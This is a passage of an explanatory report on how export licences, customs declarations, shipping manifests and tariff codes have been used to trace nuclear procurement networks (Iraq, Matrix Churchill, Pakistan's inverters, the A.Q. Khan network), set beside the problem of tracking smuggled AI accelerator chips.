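# Tracing Nuclear Procurement Through Trade Records, Compared With Tracking AI Chip Shipments

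## What records does an international purchase leave?

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few of the countries that tried to make these materials could build all the equipment at home. Iraq, Iran and Pakistan bought machine tools, special metals, pumps and electronics from foreign firms, often through middlemen who hid the real customer. A programme's procurement network consists of the buyers, middlemen, front companies and shippers it uses to obtain goods abroad. Because the goods crossed borders, the purchases left licence files, invoices, shipping papers and customs entries. Governments, inspectors and private researchers have used these records for decades to work out who was buying what.

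Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, chiefly to keep them from China, but smugglers have moved some anyway. Like shipments of nuclear equipment, shipments of accelerators come with invoices and customs entries, so experience with tracing nuclear procurement is relevant to whether anyone can use trade records to follow these chips to the data centres that run them.

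### What the two kinds of buyer need

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon needs roughly 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of this isotope by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Each needs bearings, magnets, a motor and a rotor made of high-strength aluminium, maraging steel (an unusually strong nickel steel) or carbon fibre. The plant also needs frequency converters to set the motors' speed, vacuum pumps, pressure gauges, and valves and pipes that can withstand a corrosive gas. A programme that makes its own rotors buys the metal and the machine tools instead. Most of these goods are dual-use items, which have both ordinary civilian uses and weapons or other restricted uses. Frequency converters, for instance, also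 run textile machinery.

An AI cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work as one system, and a large cluster has roughly ten thousand or more accelerators. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 or B200 usually ship inside servers, commonly eight to a server, so ten thousand of them fill 1,250 servers. At about ten kilowatts per server, that cluster draws more than twelve megawatts, not counting cooling. Its owner must also buy network switches, optical cables, storage, transformers and cooling plant, nearly all of it ordinary data-centre equipment. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

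### One consignment, from order to delivery

In a hypothetical sale, a trading company in Dubai asks an instrument maker in Ohio for 200 gauges that measure pressures close to vacuum. Both freeze-drying plants and centrifuge plants use such gauges. The trader claims to have a pharmaceutical customer nearby but is actually buying for an enrichment programme in another country.

The sale begins when the Ohio firm sends the trader a pro forma invoice, in effect a quotation, which gives the description, quantity, price and weight of the goods, according to the International Trade Administration's *Common Export Documents*. The trader replies with a purchase order. Only the two firms hold these papers, and no official sees them unless an investigator later demands the files. The technical details are probably accurate, since the buyer wants the right gauge, but the trader lies about who the customer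 is and what the gauge is for.

Gauges of this quality are on the nuclear-related control lists, so the Ohio firm needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or destination. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use items. BIS may ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares in writing who will use the goods and for what. China has its own form of statement. For other destinations, *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, requires the document only for a class of major defence equipment and lets BIS demand it case by case for anything else.

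On the statement, the trader chooses from a set of declarations: it will use the goods in its own factory, build them into a product, resell them locally, re-export them to a named country, or do something else that it must describe. It also describes its business and promises not to pass the goods on in violation of the rules. An official with personal knowledge of the facts must sign. In its instructions, BIS bars banks and freight forwarders from being listed as the final recipient but accepts brokers and distributors. It also warns that a printed letterhead is not evidence of who signed or where the goods are going. A false statement can bring a fine or prison, though this presumably deters traders abroad less than those in the United States.

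Outsiders see almost none of this. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued for licensing records and lost. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), quotes a statute, since replaced, under which the Commerce Department withheld application details unless release served the national interest. Congress can see more. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade law, covers reports to Congress that name the applicant, the item, the end user and the end user's location, subject to a confidentiality clause.

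Once the licence is granted, the Ohio firm packs the gauges and writes a commercial invoice, which customs officers use to work out duty, and a packing list, which gives the contents, weight and markings of each box. It then files an export declaration, known in the United States as Electronic Export Information. The law requires a declaration whenever the goods need a licence. If they don't, it still requires one when goods under a single commodity code are worth more than $2,500, with some exceptions such as most shipments to Canada.

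The declaration is the most detailed official record of the sale. It includes the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, a commodity code, a description, the quantity, weight and value, the carrier and the licence. The exporter must also name an "ultimate consignee", but this need not be the final user. Under the eCFR, if the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know the end user, the exporter must enter the reseller. The exporter in Ohio can therefore lawfully name the Dubai trader. The filing deadline for licensed goods is also close to departure, at 24 hours before loading for goods sent by ship and two hours before take-off for goods sent by air.

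US export-control and customs agencies can read the export declaration. Under the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the public and foreign governments cannot, unless the Commerce Secretary determines that disclosure serves the national interest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (2022) noted a rise in requests from foreign governments and repeated that the information could not be shared with them. Dubai customs therefore cannot routinely check its own import papers against the US declaration.

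The carrier next issues a bill of lading for sea freight or an air waybill for air freight. A bill of lading is the contract between the owner of the goods and the shipping line. One kind is negotiable, so the gauges can change owners while still at sea. An air waybill is not negotiable. The carrier also compiles a manifest, a list of everything aboard, and parts of it are the only records of the purchase that the public can see. For ships leaving the United States, the eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* allows publication of the shipper's name, the general character of the cargo, the number of packages, the weight, the vessel and the destination, but forbids publication of the recipient's name. The shipper can also have its own name withheld for two years at a time by filing a certificate.

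If the gauges travel by air, the public cannot see the manifest. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2020 that the disclosure law covers only watercraft, according to Justia's summary of *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). FDD's *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026), an advocacy piece from a Washington think tank, puts air cargo and cross-border trucking at close to half of US import value. It describes how investigators used manifests to expose $14.4 million of aircraft parts being shipped by sea to sanctioned Russian airlines, and argues that they would have had almost nothing to work with if the parts had gone by air. In August 2026, a proposed remedy was in the Senate's package of amendments to the annual defence bill. But the bill it is based on, as CSIS's *The Manifest Modernization Act* describes it, would make import manifests public,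 so it would do little to show who abroad receives American exports.

In Dubai, the trader or its agent files an import entry with local customs. The American equivalent suggests what that entry contains. *Entry Summary* (2024), from US Customs and Border Protection, describes a form that the importer files within ten working days and that the government uses for duty, enforcement and statistics. An importer has most reason to falsify the value and the commodity code. Its own name is likely to be real, because someone has to collect the goods.

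Some governments also ask for proof that goods arrived. BIS has a delivery verification certificate for American importers whose foreign suppliers must show that strategic goods were not diverted. Where nobody asks for such proof, the records end when the goods reach the trader's warehouse. By then the firms, the shipping line and the customs services of two countries each hold only part of the records.

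### Why a customs code does not identify a weapon part

The commodity code on the declaration comes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international numbering system for traded goods. The World Customs Organization, which runs the system, says in *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* that it has more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit code, that over 200 countries and economies use it, and that it covers more than 98 per cent of merchandise trade. Each further pair of digits narrows the category. Chapter 90 covers precision instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids or gases, and 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. Countries may add their own digits, and American exporters report ten-digit codes.

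Tyre gauges and boiler gauges share HS code 9026.20 with the 200 gauges from Ohio. The Ohio gauges are controlled because of their accuracy and the material of their sensing elements, which has to survive uranium hexafluoride. The HS code records neither property. To charge duty, customs officers need categories they can apply to the goods in front of them, whereas control lists classify goods by performance and use separate codes, which in the United States are export control classification numbers. Nelson (2021), a former nuclear-trade analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning* that the two sets of codes rarely match one to one. A controlled product can fall under many HS codes, and a single HS code can cover several control categories. His remedy was a statistical search for shipments that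 resemble known controlled ones.

The mismatch between tariff codes and export controls can be greater for chemicals. In *Mandatory synchronization of export-control and tariff classifications under STS Circular No. 2/2024*, Ong (2026) points out that a chemical may keep the same tariff code at every concentration while its control status changes at a threshold. Ong also cites integrated circuits, where one tariff group ranges from cheap commercial parts to sensitive ones, a problem that also affects AI accelerators.

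Governments have tried to link customs codes to dual-use codes. The European Union publishes a table of possible dual-use codes for each customs code, but Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, notes that the table has no legal force and that the exporter must still work out which code, if any, applies. Malaysia now requires applicants for strategic-trade permits to enter both codes and be able to explain how they correspond. This should catch careless errors but, as Ong concedes, it does nothing about exporters who never apply.

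### National totals and single shipments

Suppose a researcher in London suspects the Dubai trader. The easiest data to get are national totals, which give the value and quantity of goods under each HS code that one country sold to another in a month or a year. Most countries report these totals to the United Nations, and the *Strategic Trade Atlas 2019-2023*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), uses them to map world trade in strategic categories. The totals can show that a country has begun importing a lot of something. But they don't include company names, and 200 gauges worth perhaps $240,000 would be too few to notice among a year's American exports of pressure instruments to the Emirates.

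Researchers need shipment-level records, which are customs or shipping entries that name the parties, goods, quantity and value of a single consignment. Some countries let commercial services sell these records, and others keep them secret. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* (Godsey and Lincy, 2017) compared four such services. They mostly covered countries in Latin America, along with the United States, China, India, Russia, Ukraine and the Philippines. Pakistan published its import manifests online for free. None of the four services covered Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or any European Union member. Coverage may have changed since, but in 2017 the services missed several of the main makers of dual-use equipment and some of the busiest ports for re-export.

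Even where records were on sale, the details they included varied. Godsey and Lincy found that an entry for a shipment from China to Iran would name the Chinese sender but give only the recipient's country, while one for a shipment from Peru to Ecuador would name both companies and describe the cargo more fully. Exporters write the descriptions themselves, so anyone with something to hide can be vague. Cost is another barrier. A basic subscription to recent US imports cost about $100 a month, but six months of American data in bulk could cost $25,000.

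### Front companies, transshipment and diversion

The Dubai trader is a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer. Suppose it now repacks the gauges and sends them on through another port. Transshipment, or sending goods through an intermediate port or country, is ordinary commerce, and the eCFR only tells exporters to take special care before listing Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands or Singapore as the final destination. Once the gauges leave for the enrichment programme, the sale has become a diversion, in which goods move from the declared buyer or place to an unauthorised one. The trader, now the seller, starts a new chain of documents at that point. Its invoice can describe the gauges as "spare parts" under a different HS code and need not mention Ohio.

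Often, only a company's name connects one chain of transactions to the next. Godsey and Lincy recount that in 2009 the Wisconsin Project found from trade data that a Chinese missile exporter under a US import ban was still making dozens of sales to the United States through a subordinate company that nobody had connected with it. The US Treasury then added that company to its sanctions list. Researchers cannot always make such a connection. A team at King's College London used shipping records to confirm that a Beijing company had sent filter cloth, ventilated plastic suits and cooling-tower motors to a likely front for Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, but could not establish whether such goods then went on to North Korea, as an Indian news agency had alleged.

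### Three meanings of "tracing"

Tracing a purchase can mean different things. One is warning in time, when someone notices a suspicious order while officials can still refuse the licence or interdict the shipment (stop and seize it on its way). In the imaginary sale, three people have that chance: a salesman in Ohio who wonders why one freeze-drying plant wants 200 gauges, a licensing officer who checks whether the plant exists, and a customs inspector who has two hours before the flight. Each sees only part of the file, and that part may look normal.

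Reconstructing a purchase after the goods have gone means working out who bought what, through whom and for whom. This can take years and still succeed, because old invoices remain useful. Investigators need access to the records through search warrants, seized computers, and governments willing to combine the Ohio papers with the Dubai papers.

The final facility is the building where the gauges or servers are installed. No document in the sale from Ohio to Dubai has to contain its address. Investigators may find the address on a delivery note from the last leg of the journey, if they can obtain one, or get it from an informer or a satellite photograph.

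Any of these can happen without the others. Customs officers can stop the shipment by seizing the gauges in Dubai without knowing where the plant is. Inspectors inside a plant can copy serial numbers from gauges that no licensing officer questioned, and use them to start tracing the gauges back to Ohio.

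## What did the records of Iraq's purchases show?

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, and it bought much of the equipment in Europe and the United States. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to explain how. Albright (2001), an American nuclear analyst, observed in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a set of case studies, that no other country had described its illicit purchasing in such detail. Researchers can therefore compare what officials read in the files at the time with what Iraq was really buying.

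### How Iraq chose its suppliers

The engineers running the gas centrifuge programme knew that Iraqi workshops could not make the parts accurately enough. According to Albright, they decided in the late 1980s to buy finished parts for 50 centrifuges, buy the machinery to make more in Iraq, and stockpile materials and parts for a few thousand. They knew that a design change might make some of the parts useless, but they worried more that suppliers would stop selling.

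For the first 50 centrifuges, Iraq sent drawings of individual components to four firms: C. Plath and RO-SCH in Germany, Matrix Churchill in Britain and Schaublin in Switzerland. Iraq had already ordered machine tools from some of them, and it asked for the components as samples to show what a particular tool could do. Factories often ask for a test piece when they buy a lathe, so the request looked ordinary on paper. It can't have fooled anyone at RO-SCH, because the owner, Karl Heinz Schaab, was a centrifuge specialist who was helping the Iraqis.

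Iraq's dealings with another German firm, H+H Metalform, began with missiles. H+H made flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin, strong tubes suitable for rocket bodies or centrifuge rotors. The firm had seven people and had sales of about DM 1 million in 1984. In 1987 Iraq gave it a DM 27.4 million contract for machines to make missile tubes, of which DM 7 million was profit. When German banks refused to finance the work, Iraq provided DM 5.5 million through a Baghdad trading company, which took half of H+H in return. An official reading the full 1987 contract would have seen only a missile purchase, but H+H later agreed to supply a machine for making centrifuge rotors and introduced the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts.

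Iraq also considered buying a complete foundry to shape uranium for weapons. Its negotiators told two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, that the foundry was for tungsten. According to Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, the companies' representatives said openly that they knew this was false and were willing to sell anyway. They bid about $120 million, but officials in Baghdad turned the bid down, partly because German staff would have had to work at Al Atheer, the secret site where Iraq meant to build its bombs, and would have learned where it was. After 1989 Iraq used the bid as a shopping list and bought the equipment piece by piece from several countries. This kept foreigners away from the site and meant that no single supplier's records described a foundry.

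### What licensing officials saw

Between 1985 and August 1990 the US Commerce Department approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq, worth $1.5 billion. It did not approve another 362 applications, worth $469 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The New York Times put the value of the goods that shipped at $500 million. The licences covered aircraft, navigation equipment, machine tools, lasers, electronic test instruments and more than $96 million worth of computers.

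Few rules required officials to refuse dual-use sales to Iraq. Until August 1990, no national security controls and few foreign policy controls applied to these sales, according to *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Iraqi cases were also a tiny part of the workload. In another report, GAO (1994) counted about 336,000 licences for nuclear-related dual-use goods in fiscal years 1985 to 1992. Even if all 771 Iraqi licences had been for nuclear-related goods, they would have made up about 0.2 per cent of the total.

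An interdepartmental committee that included the Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence agencies considered nuclear-related licence applications. It reviewed 24 of the 771 cases, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis of the licence list that the Commerce Department released in March 1991. Commerce sent the committee an application for a $24,390 computer for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, but not one for a $2.8 million computer for the same buyer. It also approved $200,000 worth of computers for Al-Qaqaa, a state establishment that worked on nuclear weapon design, without consulting the committee or the Energy Department.

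The Wisconsin Project disputed the idea that officials had simply lacked information. Two applications from late 1987 listed repairing rocket cases as a purpose, and Commerce approved both within about two months. The Pentagon had warned Commerce in November 1986 that a site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles, yet Commerce kept approving equipment for it. When the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq in early 1989, Commerce did not attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated". The Wisconsin Project was campaigning to take licensing away from Commerce, and its strongest examples concern missiles and radar. Still, it is hard to blame these episodes on a lack of information. Some officials knew of the warnings and approved the sales anyway because the US government wanted the trade.

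Germany's licensing office had fewer than 100 employees to handle about 100,000 applications a year. *H+H Metalform*, on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, draws on the trial of the firm's owners and reports that the firm filed roughly 20 applications for missile-related goods over three years, all claiming civilian uses. H+H said that one flow-forming machine was for milk and oil separators, and that several hundred missile parts were for fish processing and luxury food containers. The office had no missile expert and checked none of the facts, and it repeatedly stamped the forms to say that the goods needed no licence.

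H+H was caught because an employee accidentally packed technical literature for a space programme with aluminium parts that the company had declared as civilian. Officials at Frankfurt airport seized the consignment in mid-August 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The investigation that followed sent both owners to prison, where each served less than two years. Few others went to prison. A lawyer who defended one of the owners recalled, in an account published by the Institute for Science and International Security, that most of the German proceedings over such exports ended in dismissal.

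Britain's licensing department later gave a parliamentary committee a list of nuclear materials, including uranium and plutonium, that it had authorised for export to Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Exports to Iraq Cause Furor* reported that the authorisations ran from January 1987 until three days after the invasion of Kuwait, and that nobody could yet tell whether any of the material had arrived.

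### The capacitors at Heathrow

In one case the authorities did stop the goods, because a supplier reported the order. CSI, a small Californian firm, made capacitors, which store electrical energy and can release it very quickly. It had sold them to Iraq for years, mainly for radar and radio transmitters, and it also supplied the American nuclear weapons industry. In September 1988 its president, Jerold Kowalsky, received a new Iraqi specification that he thought fitted only the detonator of a nuclear bomb. He called US Customs and the CIA, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990) recounts.

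US Customs told Kowalsky to pretend to cooperate. The buyer was Al-Qaqaa, and the middleman was Euromac, a trading company near London. The deal nearly ended in April 1989, when CSI's British agent reported that the project was over, but it resumed after Kowalsky asked for a drawing. That September, two Iraqi engineers met in London with Kowalsky and a customs agent posing as a CSI executive, and signed a contract for 85 capacitors, 40 of them of the special design. The whole order cost $10,490.

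Much of the later correspondence was about how to describe the capacitors in the paperwork. The parties agreed to call them parts for air-conditioning systems, according to *Speckman v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a European Commission of Human Rights ruling on a complaint by Euromac's exports manager, Jeanine Speckman. Al-Qaqaa then declared that it wanted them for a carbon dioxide laser, and the end-user certificate listed the same use. Speckman noticed that the certificate no longer matched the invoice and telexed her managing director, Ali Daghir, to ask which description to use. The capacitors reached Heathrow on 20 March 1990, and customs officers there replaced them with dummies. Eight days later, the officers seized the boxes as they were being taken to a Baghdad flight.

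The warning came in time, but from an engineer who understood the specification. An official with only the shipping papers would have seen $10,490 worth of air-conditioning parts. Someone outside the deal might have questioned the mismatch between the invoice and the certificate if they had compared the two.

People continued to argue about the capacitors' purpose even after the devices had been seized and the conversations taped. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament the next day that the specification suggested a trigger for a nuclear warhead (Hansard, 1990). Iraq insisted that the capacitors were for a laser. A jury convicted Daghir and Speckman in June 1991, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in 1994. The prosecution had argued only that the capacitors were for a nuclear bomb, but the judge had allowed the jury to convict if they were for any military use,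 as The Independent's *Convictions quashed over 'military use' description* explains. Daghir's lawyer had also argued that UN inspectors' findings showed no role for these capacitors in Iraq's nuclear programme, according to The Independent's *Triggers 'not vital to Iraq'* (1993). The appeal judges did not settle that point.

### Matrix Churchill and its informers

Iraq owned Matrix Churchill, the Coventry machine-tool maker it had asked for sample parts. Its front companies had bought the firm in October 1987 while telling outsiders that the money came from European and Middle Eastern investors. British intelligence knew this was false because two senior people at the firm, Mark Gutteridge and the managing director, Paul Henderson, were passing it information.

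On 30 November 1987 the licensing department received an intelligence report that Iraq meant to make munitions with the machinery it was buying. Two days later it approved Matrix Churchill's licences, according to The Independent. *Matrix Churchill Group*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, gives several reasons for such approvals: officials wanted to protect their sources and learn more, feared losing the business to other European countries, and did not realise how far Iraq's nuclear work had advanced. From 1988 junior ministers applied the export guidelines more loosely without telling Parliament. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* adds that they didn't tell Customs either.

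After a West German tip in the spring of 1990, Customs prosecuted Henderson and two colleagues over exports of machine tools for making shell fuses and rocket parts. The firm had declared the tools as civilian. The case collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, in effect accepted under cross-examination that toolmakers could have left a 1988 meeting with him believing they need not state the tools' true use. Whether the government had known the purpose of these particular contracts remained in dispute. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) maintains that Henderson had not told his intelligence contact about the firm's part in them, though Customs was defending its own decision to prosecute.

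The trial concerned conventional arms, but Matrix Churchill's workshops also made more than 600 centrifuge components of over 30 kinds during 1989 and early 1990. Iraq's buyers said the parts were for a compressor, and the export papers for the early consignments described them as "goods: metal parts", according to The Irish Times' *UK based firm sold to Iraq material of nuclear capability, paper says*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. People inside the company suspected that the parts were for a missile project. Britain did not get a full account of the factory's nuclear work, even though Henderson, who ran it, was an informer. After a meeting in April 1990, his intelligence contact recorded that Henderson was holding back part of the truth about the order.

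### How inspectors rebuilt the network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up an Action Team in 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme. Its inspectors asked Iraq what it had bought, from whom and for which project, then checked the answers against the records of suppliers, trade authorities and intelligence services. Iraq declared, for instance, that a technical team had gone to Britain at the end of 1987 and spent about £1.25 million, through a front company, on 75 items for two enrichment projects.

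The team's work on the maraging steel Iraq wanted for its rotors shows how the comparison worked. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks traces the purchase to 1988, when a French dealer visited a military factory near Falluja that was secretly making centrifuge parts. The dealer, who apparently didn't know whom he was talking to, put the Iraqis in touch with Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman in Britain, who contracted to supply 100 tonnes. Malik ordered the steel from Boehler, an Austrian firm, which believed he was buying for Pakistan. The steel needed no licence because of a gap in Austrian law, and the sellers described it as "tool steel". Ships carried 71 tonnes from Antwerp to Dubai in May 1989 and 29 tonnes in June, and both loads went on to Iraq by land.

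These shipments came to 100 tonnes, the amount Iraq declared, but Boehler had made 106. The firm said it had produced six extra tonnes in case some of the steel fell short of the specification, and that Malik had then sold the surplus to another customer. That consignment left Hamburg on a Finnish freighter that called at Dubai, Karachi and Bombay, and the payment came through a different bank from the one that had handled Iraq's order. The steel could have ended up in Iraq, Pakistan or India, all of which had centrifuge programmes. Stock accounting means comparing what was produced or imported with what can be located, and treating the difference as unexplained. The inspectors could use it to work out how much steel was missing, but not where it was.

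The inspectors made a similar count of machine tools. By the end of 1992 they had found 150 from Matrix Churchill and were still looking for another 100. Finding a machine did not show what Iraq had used it for. Few if any of these tools had belonged to the centrifuge programme before the war. But the inspectors assessed 15 of them at major sites and rated 13 as "key" or "useful" for making centrifuge parts in future.

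Court cases revealed other parts of the network. German prosecutors learned that Iraq had owned half of H+H only when they obtained a notarised agreement from 1992 in which the firm's two owners bought the shares back. In 1991 the owners were still claiming that the firm was entirely theirs. No export application would have revealed Iraq's stake, because the forms covered only the goods and their use.

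All this depended on conditions that rarely occur together. Iraq had lost a war and had to answer questions, inspectors could enter its factories, and supplier governments were embarrassed enough to open their files. These conditions arose only after Iraq had been using the network for years.

### Notices from both ends

The Security Council then tried to make such comparisons routine for future sales. It had called for a system to monitor Iraq's imports in October 1991 but did not adopt one until March 1996, in Resolution 1051. The resolution required governments to report when their exporters planned to sell Iraq an item on the monitoring lists. These reports went to a joint unit of the IAEA and the UN's Special Commission, which handled Iraq's other banned weapons. Iraq also had to notify the unit. While sanctions lasted, a separate Council committee still decided whether sales could proceed.

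Iraq had to start notifying within sixty days of the resolution. Other governments had to start later, once the heads of the UN and the IAEA had reported that they were satisfied with the preparations. The nuclear list went well beyond uranium and reactors. The *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq* includes analytical instruments for enrichment plants, and industrial equipment and machine tools, much of it the kind that Iraq had bought under civilian labels in the 1980s.

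The benefit of this design was that both the seller and Iraq were supposed to report each sale. If a German firm declared the sale of a lathe and Iraq did not, the joint unit would see the gap and could send inspectors to look for the machine. In the 1980s the same sale would have left one form among 100,000 others in one country's licensing office. The system was much weaker against smuggling, because if neither the seller nor Iraq declared a sale, there would be no mismatch. Only inspectors who found the undeclared machine in a workshop could catch such a sale. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

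### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, while there were no inspectors in Iraq, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation. The alloy, 7075-T6, was strong enough to be a possible material for centrifuge rotors. The United States had the shipment intercepted that year, so the tubes never reached Iraq and American analysts could study the purchase in detail.

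The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges and repeated this in ten assessments between June 2001 and July 2002. It mainly argued that the tubes' dimensions and finish had to meet such tight tolerances that they could not be meant for rockets. One scientist summed up this view for The Washington Post (2003) by saying that so much precision would be a waste of money on artillery rockets. The CIA also said that Iraq had agreed to pay a premium price, which suggested that it valued the tubes highly.

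Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department, which ran the American enrichment programme, disagreed. By May 2001 they had found that the tubes fitted rocket launchers Iraq already used, according to Musings on Iraq (2018), a history blog. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* points out that the alloy and dimensions were identical to those of tubes Iraq had acquired for rockets in the 1980s. The dimensions were far from ideal for a centrifuge, and before 1991 Iraq had already tested much better centrifuges than these tubes would have allowed. Iraq had also made the purchase fairly openly and haggled over the price, which would be strange for a secret weapons programme.

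The Energy Department checked the claim about price by asking an American manufacturer to quote for the same tubes. The quote was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. The department's experts also saw no sign that Iraq was seeking the hundreds of thousands of other specialised components that a plant with thousands of centrifuges would have needed. The administration did cite attempts to buy magnets, but these are only one of many parts a centrifuge needs.

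The agencies settled their joint position in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 by voting. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority with the help of several military agencies. The Energy and State Departments dissented. The Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges, but its vote carried no extra weight on a question about centrifuge engineering. Its intelligence office also weakened the department's dissent by accepting, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

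In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that he had no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The US Senate's intelligence committee agreed in 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee found that even the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, and it especially criticized the CIA's technical analysis.

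The analysts knew the tubes' specification, quantity, price and supplier, which is more than most licensing officers ever see, yet most of the agencies still got the tubes' purpose wrong. Much of their error came from asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, rather than whether a centrifuge programme was more likely than a rocket programme to order them. An order for an unusual alloy is good evidence of enrichment if nobody else wants that alloy, but Iraq's rocket makers had wanted this one, in these dimensions, for more than a decade.

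Iraq's earlier records provided most of the evidence that could help determine whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. They showed which tubes its rockets used and that its real centrifuge programme had sought maraging steel, magnets, bearings and flow-forming machines at about the same time. The absence of such orders in 2001 did not rule out a secret programme, because governments had missed or misread many of these purchases in the 1980s. But if Iraq had been planning to install 60,000 rotors, it would have needed as many bearings and motors, and hiding those orders while buying the tubes openly would have made little sense.

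## What exposed the A.Q. Khan network?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a company helping to build a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands. He took Dutch and German centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan wanted a bomb urgently after India's nuclear test of May 1974, and it put Khan in charge of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. His procurement network bought the equipment that Pakistan could not make. He later used many of the same suppliers to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

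The network collapsed in the winter of 2003–04, soon after Italian authorities took five containers of centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya. British and American intelligence services had been watching the network for more than three years by then, and they knew which containers to take. The seizure is therefore weaker evidence that trade controls work than people often claim.

### Pakistan's inverters

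In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters, also called frequency converters, from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, a firm in Swindon, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials suspected the inverters were really for a centrifuge plant. They could find no British law that would let them stop the sale, so they did nothing.

This account comes from a British note that reached the US State Department in March 1978, which Locke (1978) passed to a senior colleague in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. By then Emerson had received a second Pakistani enquiry, and its slightly different specification made British experts more certain of the purpose. The British thought they had time to change the regulations before these goods left the country. Locke told the British that Washington had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges.

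Changing the rules for inverters took more than seven months. Meanwhile, the German company TEAM bought a consignment from Emerson for Pakistan, and Frank Allaun, a British MP, began asking about it in Parliament. In July a minister replied that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants had not needed a licence when TEAM bought it but now did (Hansard, 1978). That wording probably left out inverters because of their textile uses, which India's foreign minister pointed out to the Rajya Sabha (1978), India's upper house.

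An Emerson order for Pakistan left Tilbury docks in August 1978. Britain did not require licences for inverters until 9 November. In Hansard (1979), Allaun complained that the government had told him the order was not relevant to nuclear weapons. In another question there, he said that a third of the order had already gone and the rest was in the factory.

The ban may have come too late to matter much. A news item in a Foreign Office file, *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), reports that Emerson refused to abandon a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters. Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, as well as engineers who could maintain them. Another part of the file, *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), adds that Pakistan had enough design information to order copies from an ordinary electronics manufacturer.

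Britain asked the other exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt similar controls. The group's list covered only goods made specifically for nuclear use. According to a British assessment described in the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978), Pakistan was buying its inverters "piecemeal", which made it harder for any one supplier to recognise that they were for a centrifuge plant.

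Over the next three years the United States sent foreign governments about 300 formal requests to block sensitive sales. The US arms control agency believed that the tighter controls delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. But the agency was judging its own government's campaign, and it could only guess how fast Pakistan would otherwise have progressed. Historians do not yet know how the British first found out about the inverters, so it is unclear whether trade records or an informer revealed them.

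### Libya's order

Libya gave the network its biggest job. In September 2000, Libya received two sample centrifuges of an advanced Pakistani type that inspectors call the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 more, and later 10,000, along with the pipes, vacuum equipment and drive systems for a complete plant. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the London defence institute RUSI, estimates that the network had to buy or make about a million parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) lists 13 countries where the agency found suppliers.

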